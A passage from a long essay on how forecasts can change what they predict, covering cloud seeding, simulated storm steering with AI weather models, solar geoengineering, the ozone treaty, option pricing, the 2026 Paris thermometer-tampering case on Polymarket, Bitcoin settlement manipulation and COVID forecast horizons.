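States are funding cloud seeding before this question is settled. Utah recently set aside $16 million. The head of Nevada's programme told Boise State Public Radio that it produces about 50,000 acre-feet of water in a winter, or some 62 million cubic metres, at less than $10 per acre-foot. At the rates measured on the three Idaho days, that would take between about 70 and 370 hours of seeding in suitable cloud. This is possible over a whole winter, but it is far more than anyone has measured directly.

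### Forecasts as a cause of seeding

Crews can seed clouds only when the right ones are overhead, and aircraft and pilots need notice. Operators therefore plan flights with the help of weather models, which GAO lists among the technologies in regular use. In August 2026 Rainmaker flew seven drone missions in three hours over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula, in response to a low-pressure system strengthening in the Gulf of Alaska. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) estimates that the missions produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of water. If the models had put the storm somewhere else, the crew would presumably not have flown and the missions would not have produced that water.

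Forecasts can also stop a seeding flight. States commonly require operators to suspend seeding when the snowpack is already deep, or when forecasters expect floods or other severe weather. So a forecast of moderate snow can lead to slightly more snow, while a forecast of a dangerous storm leaves the storm slightly weaker than seeding would have made it.

The test for isolation is again to replace the forecast with a random number. If this produces a false forecast of clear sky when there is good cloud, the crew stays at home and the basin loses a few per cent of its snow. A false forecast of cloud on a clear day sends the crew up but adds no snow. The forecast therefore affects snowfall only when the cloud is really there. Even then it has no effect if the crew would have gone anyway because their own radar showed suitable cloud, just as dam keepers with good gauges can ignore a forecast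 of the river.

The effect is small compared with ordinary forecast error. If a storm would drop 20 millimetres of water as snow and seeding adds 5 per cent, the two possible forecasts lead to outcomes one millimetre apart. Day-ahead forecasts of mountain snowfall are often wrong by a fifth or more, which here is at least four millimetres.

A forecaster who ignored seeding altogether would take a long time to notice her mistake. If her errors have a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the error of her average over n storms has a standard deviation of 30/√n per cent. For a 3 per cent effect to be twice that size, she needs

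n = (2 × 30 / 3)² = 400 seeded storms.

Forecasts made a few hours to a day or so ahead therefore already affect winter snowfall in a seeded basin, but so weakly that forecasters can treat it as isolated for nearly every purpose. Rain and snow elsewhere remain isolated from such forecasts. The seeded area is growing, though. The World Meteorological Organization counted at least 50 countries with weather-modification programmes in 2015, and in 2020 China announced plans to be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025.

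### Pushing a chaotic atmosphere

Seeding a cloud with silver iodide adds a little snow in the seeded area. Some researchers hope to produce a much larger effect by exploiting the atmosphere's sensitivity to initial conditions, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1963 with three equations for a heated fluid. The solution to his equations traces a path shaped like a butterfly's wings, circling one wing for a while and then crossing to the other. Two paths that start almost together soon separate and may later be on opposite wings. The real atmosphere behaves similarly, which is why weather forecasts deteriorate after several days.

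In the early 2000s the American meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using this sensitivity to control hurricanes. Forecasters already had a technique for finding which starting state of a weather model best fits their observations. Hoffman and his colleagues used it to search for a small change to the starting state that would send a simulated hurricane somewhere else.

Earlier attempts tried to change the storm itself. In Project Stormfury, which ran from the 1960s to the 1980s, American researchers flew into hurricanes and seeded them with silver iodide to try to weaken them. According to GAO, the government gave up partly because it couldn't tell the effects of seeding from the storms' natural changes, and partly because hurricanes turned out to contain too little supercooled water and plenty of natural ice.

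Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun gave Hoffman's idea a more realistic test in 2022, with what they called a control simulation experiment. One run of a model stands in for nature, and a simulated forecaster sees it only through imperfect observations. She makes a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If some go wrong, she uses the difference between the best and worst forecasts to design a small push, which she applies to the "nature" run. She then repeats the process with new observations. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes this method and points out that most of the studies it inspired used toy models.

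In Lorenz's three-equation model, repeated pushes can keep the path on one wing indefinitely. Miyoshi and Sun's method for doing this fails if its forecasts cover fewer than 200 time steps and works best with 300, according to *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024). That paper's own method makes fuller use of the set of forecasts, and works with shorter forecasts and smaller pushes. Better use of predictions thus reduces the force needed, as von Neumann had expected.

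Japan's Moonshot programme, a government scheme for ambitious research, funds some of this work. One of its goals is to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). The programme funded *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), which tests ways of preventing extremes in another of Lorenz's simplified models.

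### The smallest push that anyone can aim

How far ahead a controller must see depends on how fast small differences grow. For large-scale weather, models give doubling times of roughly one and a half to two and a half days, so two days is a fair round figure. (Differences within a single thunderstorm grow much faster.) Let ε be the size of a push as a fraction of the difference between the weather on two unrelated days. After t days the push has grown to about

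ε × 2^(t/2).

It has changed the weather completely when this reaches 1, which takes

t = 2 log₂(1/ε) days.

A push of one thousandth needs ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and ten doublings take 20 days.

| Size of push | Days to take full effect if differences double every 1.5 days | Every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5 | 7 |
| One hundredth | 10 | 13 |
| One thousandth | 15 | 20 |
| One millionth | 30 | 40 |

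To aim a push, a controller must be able to predict the weather with and without it until the push takes effect. Her errors about the present state of the atmosphere grow at the same rate as the push does. If those errors start at size δ, her forecasts become useless after 2 log₂(1/δ) days. A push of size ε takes effect before then only if ε is larger than δ.

That condition does not depend on the doubling time. In this simple model, the smallest push that a controller can aim is about as large as her error in measuring the atmosphere. If her forecasts are useful for ten days, δ is about 1/32, so a push of one thousandth is too small for her to aim. To aim a push that small, she would need forecasts that were useful for 20 days.

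Real controllers could do somewhat better than the formula suggests. They could push where the atmosphere is most sensitive, which would take less energy. They could also push repeatedly and correct their mistakes after each new set of observations, as in Miyoshi and Sun's experiments. Still, forecasts that are skillful further ahead make smaller pushes useful. A push too small to aim, such as the waste heat of a forecasting computer, changes the weather without changing anyone's probabilities for it, so the weather stays isolated.

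Studies with AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead forecasts can be skilful. Meteorologists long put the limit at about two weeks. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to search for the starting states that would have produced the best forecasts of the weather in 2020. With these, GraphCast's forecasts stayed skilful for more than 30 days. Taken at face value, a 30-day range means someone could aim a push about 1/33,000 the size of its intended effect.

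Nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that followed. The improved starting states also helped much less when the researchers put them into a different AI model, which suggests that they partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that at least one AI model lets very small differences grow too slowly, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The results give some reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit, but they don't show that a forecaster with better instruments would get to 30 days.

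### Steering storms in AI models

AI weather models have also made it much easier to look for useful pushes. Finding the best time, place and strength for a push requires running a model many times, which *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) considers impractical for a full physical model of the atmosphere. AI models run far faster, and researchers can also use them to calculate directly how each change to the starting state would affect the forecast.

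Several groups have now looked for small changes in starting conditions that would alter a hurricane's track. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reports that Hakim and Agrawal took five ordinary hurricanes that had travelled north over the western Atlantic and looked for starting states that would bring them ashore the way Hurricane Sandy came in 2012. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the Chinese AI model FuXi to find the small changes that most affect a cyclone's track over five days. These changes also grew in a conventional weather model, so they were not just a quirk of the AI.

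*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) is the most direct proposal for steering real storms. In a simulation of Hurricane Sandy using the AI model Aurora, they warmed and moistened the air once, at two or three sensitive places, seven days before the storm came ashore. This moved its simulated track by about 322 kilometres. Similar changes made the simulated Texas freeze of 2021 about 10 °C less severe and reduced the moisture flowing in a simulated 2022 atmospheric river, a long band of wet air, by about 5 per cent.

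The researchers warmed the air at each site by 6.7 to 10.4 °C, so these pushes are not tiny. Their size is unsurprising, because by the arithmetic above a push can double only three and a half times in seven days, growing by a factor of about eleven. Huang and colleagues describe the warming as a simulation of cloud seeding, but seeding as crews now practise it would probably warm the air far less, even counting the heat that growing ice releases as it takes up vapour. Freezing a gram of supercooled water in every kilogram of air, which is more than most winter mountain clouds hold, warms the air by only a third of a degree. They treat the means of delivering the push as an open problem.

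Aurora learned from real weather, and nobody can yet check whether the atmosphere would respond to an artificial push as the model does. Reports of the work have also exaggerated the simulated effect. ASU News' *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (2026) invites readers to imagine raising the low temperature of the Texas freeze by 50 degrees Fahrenheit, but the simulated change was 10 degrees Celsius, or 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone may have converted the 10 degrees as a thermometer reading instead of a temperature difference.

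If weather steering worked, forecasts would trigger it by design. Upmanu Lall told ASU News that constant control would make the Earth dull, and that he would steer the weather only when a destructive event looked likely. Under that policy, drizzle would stay isolated from its forecast, but a forecast of a hurricane striking New York would lead people to try to prevent the strike.

Governments might still hesitate, because a storm steered away from one coast may reach another. Huang and colleagues expect cross-border disputes over liability and consent. An international convention in force since 1978 bans hostile use of such techniques, but it does not settle who would be responsible for a well-meant intervention that went wrong.

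For now, the track of a hurricane is isolated from every forecast. If effective pushes become available, the track will probably become reflexive first at ranges of around a week. A push made one day ahead grows by a factor of only 1.4, so a day-ahead forecast would come too late for a small push to help. Several weeks ahead, nobody knows which push to make. Better forecasts would extend the reflexive range, and such improvements are becoming easier to make. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction to an AI weather model that makes it competitive with the best operational forecasts of cyclone strength, from 12 hours to seven days ahead. The language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the correction in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

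### Dimming the sun

Cooling the planet does not require tracking individual storms. Stratospheric aerosol injection would use aircraft or balloons to put fine reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly ten kilometres up. The particles would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Volcanic eruptions have already cooled the planet this way. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the world cooled by about 0.5 °C for a few years after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991. The eruption released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide.

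The cost would be low by the standards of climate policy. Wake Smith, who studies how such a programme might operate, estimated in 2020 that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that climate extremes did $417 billion of damage in 2024 alone. Many governments could afford Smith's figure, but they would also need a fleet of high-altitude aircraft and would have to run the programme for years in view of everyone who objected to it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature.

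So far, research on solar radiation modification consists mostly of computer modelling. Worldwide funding for it was about $340 million between 2007 and 2025, half of it public, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office. ARIA, a research agency sponsored by the British government, is supporting five small outdoor experiments, although the government opposes deployment. Small experiments of this kind release at most about a tonne of material, and some release none.

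Deliberate intervention in the climate is also attracting private money. The Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, has launched 213 balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them, though the quantities are too small to measurably affect the climate. Researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland to discuss such intervention, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard says states and companies are increasingly looking for a strategic edge in the technology.

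Opposition has grown along with the funding. Mexico announced a ban after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. The campaigner Church (2026) writes in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, and that some African and Pacific governments favour an agreement never to use the technology. Tennessee outlawed cloud seeding and some other forms of weather modification in 2024, and legislators in at least nine other American states introduced similar bills. The term "weather modification" can cover both seeding and solar geoengineering, as GAO (2026) explains, so one law may stop both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes bans on research, arguing that scientists should be free to find out what is wrong with these techniques as well as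 what is right.

Next year's global temperature is isolated at present, since nobody has the equipment to change it appreciably by then. The temperature several decades ahead is already reflexive, because forecasts of warming have helped persuade governments to restrict emissions. Climate scientists allow for this by publishing separate projections for different levels of emissions. It is much harder to say how strongly the forecasts have affected the temperature, because high fuel prices and cheap solar panels would have reduced emissions somewhat without them.

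A working programme to inject particles into the stratosphere would let forecasts influence the climate at much shorter lead times. Particles from Pinatubo's eruption cooled the world within about a year, so a warning of extreme heat two years away could prompt governments to prevent it. But an outsider's forecast would make no difference if the operators used their own measurements to hold the temperature at an agreed level.

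### Forecasts that helped save the ozone layer

A trusted forecast has changed a physical quantity across the whole globe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. They expected roughly a tenth of the ozone to be lost in the long run if production continued. Nobody had observed any loss at the time, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

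In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which no forecast had predicted. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut their use of CFCs by half, and later amendments turned this into a near-total ban. Forecasts were only part of the reason for the treaty, since the hole also made the danger more vivid. But when the countries signed, scientists had not yet established the hole's cause, and the negotiators had relied heavily on models of what CFCs would do to ozone worldwide over the following decades.

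The years before the ozone hole's discovery offer a rough test of whether governments would have acted if the models had predicted little ozone loss. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and American pressure for further controls faded. This fits the view that action depended on the forecasts, but the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, took office in 1981 and may also explain the change.

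Forecasts of severe ozone loss helped prevent that loss by prompting controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world without those controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. With the controls in place, a United Nations assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the globe and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

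Acting to protect the ozone layer was unusually easy. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and hardly anyone wanted less ozone. Carbon dioxide has far more producers, and if people could set the planet's temperature, they would disagree about what it should be. The ozone case therefore doesn't show that people will respond to every trusted forecast about the planet.

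The ozone layer also shows that how much a forecast can change the outcome depends on how far ahead it looks. The main CFCs survive for roughly 50 to 100 years, so by 1987 the chlorine that would attack the ozone in 1988 was already in the air. A forecast published in 1987 could not have changed the next year's ozone by much, but ozone levels in the 2060s depended on whether governments believed the forecast.

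## Markets, bets and tampering with the measurement

The US federal government banned CFC spray cans four years after the forecast that prompted the ban. Traders can respond to a forecast of a share price within seconds, and their trades directly change the price.

### How a price absorbs a forecast

Suppose a share trades at 100, and a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that it will reach 120 in a month. Anyone who buys at 100 now expects to gain 20 per cent, when investments of similar risk pay perhaps 1 per cent a month. Buyers therefore offer more than 100, and owners refuse to sell for so little. The price rises until the expected return matches that of similar investments, at 120/1.01, or about 118.80. Nearly all of the predicted rise happens on the first day, although nobody is trying to manipulate the price.

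Today's price is therefore reflexive. Next month's price may or may not be, depending on what else determines it by then. If another company is certain to buy every share for 120 in cash at the end of the month, owners will get 120 whatever the forecast was. Most shares have no guaranteed buyout, so their price next month will depend on what traders then expect profits to be many years ahead, and an error in a trusted forecast may still be affecting the price when the month ends.

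The simple model with α works for prices as well as probabilities. If the share would have stayed at 100 without a forecast, and α is 0.9, a forecast of 120 leads to a price of 118 and a forecast of 90 leads to 91, so the forecaster looks accurate either way. Traders with information of their own could bet against her, which would lower α, but the better her record, the fewer would dare. Even if she sells the forecast privately to one large hedge fund instead of publishing it, the fund's purchases will raise the price.

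### Option prices after the Black-Scholes formula

A theory of what prices should be can have the same effect as a forecast. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option is worth. Its inputs are the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves. For a share at 100 with a volatility of 30 per cent a year, a three-month option to buy at 100 is worth about 6 if interest is zero. If the option was selling for 8, a trader could sell it, buy some of the shares to offset the risk, and expect a profit. If enough traders did this, they would push the price down towards 6.

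The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied what followed, partly with Yuval Millo. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried on the floor of the new options exchange in Chicago. By MacKenzie's account, market prices commonly differed from the formula's by 30 to 40 per cent in the exchange's first months. The economist Mark Rubinstein analysed trades from 1976 to 1978 and found that gaps of about 2 per cent were typical.

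Nobody observes volatility directly, which complicates any such measurement. The option selling for 8 fits the formula if the share's volatility is 40 per cent. A stricter test compares options on the same share with different strike prices, which should all imply the same volatility if the formula is right. They nearly did until the stock market crash of October 1987, perhaps partly because of the formula itself. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have implied a higher volatility than the rest.

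Researchers dispute how much of the early convergence the formula caused. The exchange opened only weeks before the formula appeared in print, so few of its prices predate publication. Trading also became cheaper in those years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic and would have helped traders remove mispricing whatever method they used. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh found that similar contracts in Johannesburg had traded fairly close to the formula's values about sixty years before it was published. MacKenzie's case is still plausible, since traders are known to have used the sheets, but the evidence cannot separate the effect of the sheets from that of a maturing market.

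### How a bet creates a stake

Prices are reflexive because people trade on forecasts of them. Markets can also disturb other quantities by giving strangers a reason to alter them.

A gas supplier, for instance, loses money in a mild winter. Since the late 1990s it has been able to buy a weather derivative, a contract that pays according to a measurement of the weather. The usual measurement is heating degree days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature fell below 18 °C, added up over the winter. If the contract pays the supplier for every degree day short of an agreed total, the payment covers its losses from a mild winter. But the firm that sold the contract, which may be a hedge fund on another continent, now loses money if the supplier's city has a mild winter. The contract has moved the supplier's unavoidable stake in the weather to a firm that chose to take it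 on. When two people who have no gas to sell make the same bet, they create two new, opposite stakes.

The British Parliament acted against this danger in 1774, after bets on the deaths of strangers had become common, by banning people from insuring lives in which they had no interest. Prediction markets don't require their users to have an interest in the events they bet on. Users trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract on an event with a 20 per cent chance costs about 20 cents (Zonebourse, *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d'un scandale crypto*). Monthly trading on the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

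Someone who owns N of these contracts and can raise the chance of the event by Δ gains N × Δ dollars on average by doing so. If she owns 20,000 contracts, raising the chance by 50 percentage points is worth $10,000, and she will be tempted if the cost and the risk of punishment come to less than that. Anyone with an internet connection can therefore buy the stake that the general argument requires, although they must still be able to alter the outcome. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports fears that new markets on drug trials and flight cancellations will encourage people to interfere with the trials or get flights cancelled.

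### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Few people can change the temperature of a city, but in April 2026 Polymarket's bets on Paris's daily high temperature depended on a single sensor, which the French weather service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport.

Shortly before 18:00 on 6 April, bettors were 95 per cent sure that the day's maximum would be 18 °C, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. Within about an hour, the sensor's reading rose by roughly 4 °C in 12 minutes and soon fell back. Reports of the peak range from 21 to 22.5 °C. Other stations around Paris stayed near 18 °C. An account opened two days earlier had staked less than $30 on 21 °C, at odds implying a 0.2 per cent chance, and won $13,990. CzechCrunch's *Sázkaři na Polymarketu zřejmě vzali fén a zmanipulovali pařížský teploměr* adds that a second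 bet, on the temperature passing 18 °C, brought in $2,254.

Weather enthusiasts at the French association Infoclimat noticed the jump but at first suspected a faulty sensor or an evening storm. ITC.ua's *Найгарячіша ставка* reports that on 15 April, at about 21:30, the reading jumped again, from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. No other station in the Paris area recorded anything similar, and half an hour later the reading was back to about 16 °C. Some outlets give the rise as 18 to 22 °C, apparently measuring from the day's earlier maximum. This time the account xX25Xx turned $119 into more than $21,000. The stake was over 25 times the account's usual bet, and its owner later deleted the account.

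Most reports put the winnings for the two days at $34,000 to $37,000, but dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket* gives more than $280,000 for three accounts on 15 April alone. Total betting on each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

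Meteorologists suspected that someone had held a heater, perhaps a battery-powered hair dryer, near the sensor. This would have been easy, because the station stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence, and had no camera, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). The drop in humidity is also consistent with a heater, because warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. Boiling water, which some bettors suggested, would more likely have raised it.

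Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the service complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with its data system. It told DL News that it was relying on "physical findings" on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data, but it hasn't made those findings public. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a sensor at Le Bourget, a smaller airport. It did not announce the change or reverse the payouts, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026).

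The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to a specialist police office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The case revealed that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, which makes the winners harder to trace. In July the regulator ordered internet providers to block the site. Polymarket (2026) replied that it would challenge the order and was talking to the cybercrime prosecutors. As of early December, no arrest or charge was publicly known. The use of a hair dryer is therefore still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown publicly that the winners were the people who heated the sensor, though two such coincidences are hard to explain otherwise.

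If someone did heat the sensor, they warmed perhaps a few bucketfuls of air. The temperature of the city, which the bets were nominally about, was as isolated as ever, but anyone with a household appliance could alter the record that settled them. A forecaster scored against that record has the same problem as the bettors who lost, because she could have predicted the weather on 15 April perfectly and still been marked wrong by 4 °C. Tampering can also hurt people who never placed a bet. A weather-risk executive points out in Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța* that airports use these readings to calculate take-off distances and to decide when to de-ice aircraft.

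### The effect of the forecast and the effect of the bet

Tampering with a record does not necessarily make it depend on a forecast. Suppose the culprit had decided a week in advance to heat the sensor on 15 April, whatever anyone predicted. The reading would have jumped after every possible forecast, so the record would count as isolated even though somebody falsified it. A good forecaster would have to anticipate the tampering, just as it would a cold front.

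In practice the forecast probably does matter, because it influences the odds. xX25Xx's $119 bought over 21,000 contracts at roughly half a cent each. If forecasters had thought the outcome as likely as not, the contracts would have cost about 50 cents each, and $119 would have bought 238 of them. The resulting profit of $119 would hardly justify going to the airport to heat the thermometer with a hair dryer. Betting against the forecast of a cool evening was so cheap because the forecast was confident and correct about the air temperature.

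Better forecasting can therefore make a record easier to exploit, even while the quantity it records stays isolated. As forecasts improve and people trust them more, the odds on most questions move closer to 0 or 100 per cent, so a would-be tamperer needs less money to bet on the unlikely outcome. Other traders limit this, because someone must sell her the contracts at half a cent, and after the Paris case sellers may ask for more.

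### The case for weather markets

Four months after the second jump, Kalshi and The Weather Company announced a partnership. The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's app, supplies data to settle some of Kalshi's weather bets and shows Kalshi's odds to its readers. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category had grown 500 per cent in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion annually. Gil describes these markets as far less vulnerable than others to insider trading, because people have very little control over the weather. Ice cream shops and logistics firms can also use them to offset losses.

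The argument is right about insider trading, since a minister may know about an air strike before the public does, but no official has secret knowledge of next Tuesday's rain. But the Paris fraud did not require knowing the weather in advance, because whoever heated the sensor could produce the winning number themselves.

On 14 August, Kalshi replaced the National Weather Service with The Weather Company as the source for its bets on New York's highest temperature. Whether that makes tampering harder depends on how many instruments produce each figure and who guards them. The Weather Company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts, which gives it an interest in how much people bet, but not in which side wins.

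### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Bettors can also move the quantity itself if it is a price and they only need to move it for a moment. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied the contract's first months, looking for people who bought it and then, just before the close, bought or sold enough Bitcoin to make their side win.

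Trading on Binance, the largest exchange, could quickly move the contract's settlement price even though that price combined many exchanges, because traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges closely in line. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 per cent. The rise was about four times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even and a small push could decide it. Within ten seconds of these close finishes, about a quarter of the late price movement had reversed, whereas real news about Bitcoin would have moved the price for longer.

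Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all. In ordinary windows, a side with at least a 90 per cent chance just before the close lost 1 per cent of the time. In the suspect windows, such a side lost 34 per cent of the time when the late trading went against it. Just 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in these windows and broke even in the rest, while ordinary customers lost $7.6 million.

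Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Picking windows with heavy late trading is bound to turn up more upsets, whatever the traders' motives, and the 821 accounts include only winners. Хакер's *Трейдеры «выкачивают» миллионы из Polymarket* (2026) notes that the researchers could not prove intent or show that the same people held the bets and traded on Binance. Dealers who had sold the contracts might have been trading Bitcoin to offset their own risk, but they would have had little risk left once a bet was nearly decided.

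The evidence from after Polymarket changed its settlement rule is more convincing. Dai and colleagues had recommended longer contracts, or settlement on an average price. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract already showed only a 7 per cent rise in late trading, with no detectable effect on the price. In August Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, first over 30 seconds and then over 60. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as before. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than in ordinary windows. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in suspect windows in the 79 days before the switch, but only $8,000 over an equal period afterwards. Accounts chosen for their past winnings would usually do worse later, but hardly by that much.

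Dai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which other traders saw through attempts to push a prediction market's odds, and a 2008 study by Rhode and Strumpf which found that the effects of past attempts in real markets soon wore off. Those manipulators were trying to change the forecast, whereas the manipulators in the Bitcoin case changed the outcome, so traders could not undo the damage by correcting the odds.

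### Averages, several stations and audits

The same remedies apply to thermometers. A daily maximum is about the worst statistic to bet on, because a single false spike can set it. But warming a sensor by 5 °C for 12 minutes raises its daily average by only 5 × 12/1,440, or about 0.04 °C.

Using several stations also helps, but how much depends on how the organisers combine the readings. Suppose the true maxima at five stations are 17.6, 17.8, 18.0, 18.1 and 18.3 °C, and someone heats the thermometer at the third station until it reads 22.0 °C.

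| Figure used to settle the bet | Without heating | With heating |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum at the heated station | 18.0 °C | 22.0 °C |
| Average of the five maxima | 17.96 °C | 18.76 °C |
| Median of the five maxima | 18.0 °C | 18.1 °C |

If the bet is on the nearest whole degree, the culprit still wins when it is settled by the average, which now rounds to 19, but to win with the median she has to heat three stations on the same evening. A payment that rises gradually with the temperature, as in most weather derivatives, also removes the temptation to push the temperature just past a threshold, because a tenth of a degree can never turn a losing bet into a large win.

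Using several sources protects a record only if the sources are independent. Pushing the price of Bitcoin up or down on one exchange also moves it on others, whereas heating one thermometer doesn't change the readings of those nearby. The sources may also share an interest in the result. Libor, a benchmark interest rate once used in trillions of dollars of contracts, was an average of rates submitted by a panel of banks, excluding the highest and lowest quarter. Traders whose profits depended on Libor still got staff at several banks to submit false figures, and regulators began fining the banks heavily in 2012.

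Audits work well for the weather, because anyone can compare a station with its neighbours. Unpaid volunteers spotted the first Paris temperature jump. But an audit protects a bet only if the market waits for the result before paying, and Polymarket let the payouts stand. Holding winnings for a few days and settling on a figure that the weather service had checked would have foiled the hair-dryer tampering with little trouble.

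All these measures make tampering harder but not impossible, so a record needs more protection when people can win more. For temperatures, enough protection should usually be feasible. Nobody can warm a whole city for an evening, and a record that depends on enough guarded instruments is nearly as well isolated as the air itself. Averaging protects a share price much less, because a trusted forecast of 120 moves the price on every day of the month being averaged.

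## Replies from cost and lead time

No one has the means to warm a whole city for an evening, and defenders of isolated targets can generalize from such limits. They can argue that a forecast disturbs its target only if someone will change the target by enough to matter, in the time left before the outcome and at a price they think worth paying. They can grant any amount of technical progress, because powerful people would still run out of time and have other uses for their money.

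### Budget, lead time and tolerance

To make the reply exact, let T be the lead time, B the most that people will spend on altering the target, and ε the largest difference that the forecaster is prepared to ignore. An event is isolated relative to these three limits if

|P(event | do(F)) − P(event | do(F′))| ≤ ε

for all forecasts F and F′ issued a time T before the outcome, when the people who react spend no more than B. For a quantity such as a river's level, the difference between expected values replaces the difference between probabilities. If ε is zero, and T and B are whatever people really have and would really spend, this is the original definition of isolation.

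An asteroid on course for the Earth shows how much T matters. With an hour's warning, making it miss would require changing its speed by about 1.8 kilometres per second, which no existing machine could do. With ten years' warning, a change of 7 millimetres per second would be enough. The collision is therefore isolated at one hour and reflexive at ten years, provided B covers a suitable rocket.

What people will spend depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a space mission costs $1 billion, has an 80 per cent chance of success and would prevent $50 billion of damage. A government that compares expected costs and benefits will launch it only if the probability p of an impact satisfies

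p × 0.8 × 50 > 1,

or in other words if p is above 2.5 per cent. Forecasts of 0.1, 1 and 2 per cent all lead to the same decision, so the reaction function is flat over that range and drops at 2.5 per cent. If the mission cost only $100 million, the drop would come at 0.25 per cent. Falling costs can thus make a target reflexive for forecasts that people used to ignore.

### Epidemic forecasts that stop before policy can act

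Epidemiologists have deliberately used short lead times. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected weekly forecasts from 13 teams between October and December 2020. The teams predicted reported cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, but the organisers judged them mainly on the first two. The "two-week" forecasts looked only 12 days ahead, and the organisers expected new restrictions to have little effect on the numbers in that time. Boeken and colleagues cite this practice as a way round the problem in their social-distancing example, where every forecast of an outbreak is wrong.

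The practice relies on the delay before restrictions affect reported numbers. An infected person takes several days to develop symptoms, and more days pass before a positive test reaches the national count, so restrictions imposed today hardly show in reported cases for about a week. They take even longer to show in deaths. The organisers originally thought deaths could be predicted up to four weeks ahead, whatever governments did in the meantime. They extended the same horizon to cases during the quiet summer of 2020, but when restrictions began changing quickly in the autumn, they removed the three- and four-week forecasts from the default view of their website.

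The table shows the average errors for Germany's weekly totals. It compares the median of the teams' forecasts with a naive rule that repeats the latest weekly figure.

| Forecast | Average error, combined forecast | Average error, naive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, one week ahead | 11,534 | 18,475 |
| Cases, two weeks ahead | 37,620 | 32,690 |
| Deaths, one week ahead | 200 | 479 |
| Deaths, two weeks ahead | 334 | 835 |

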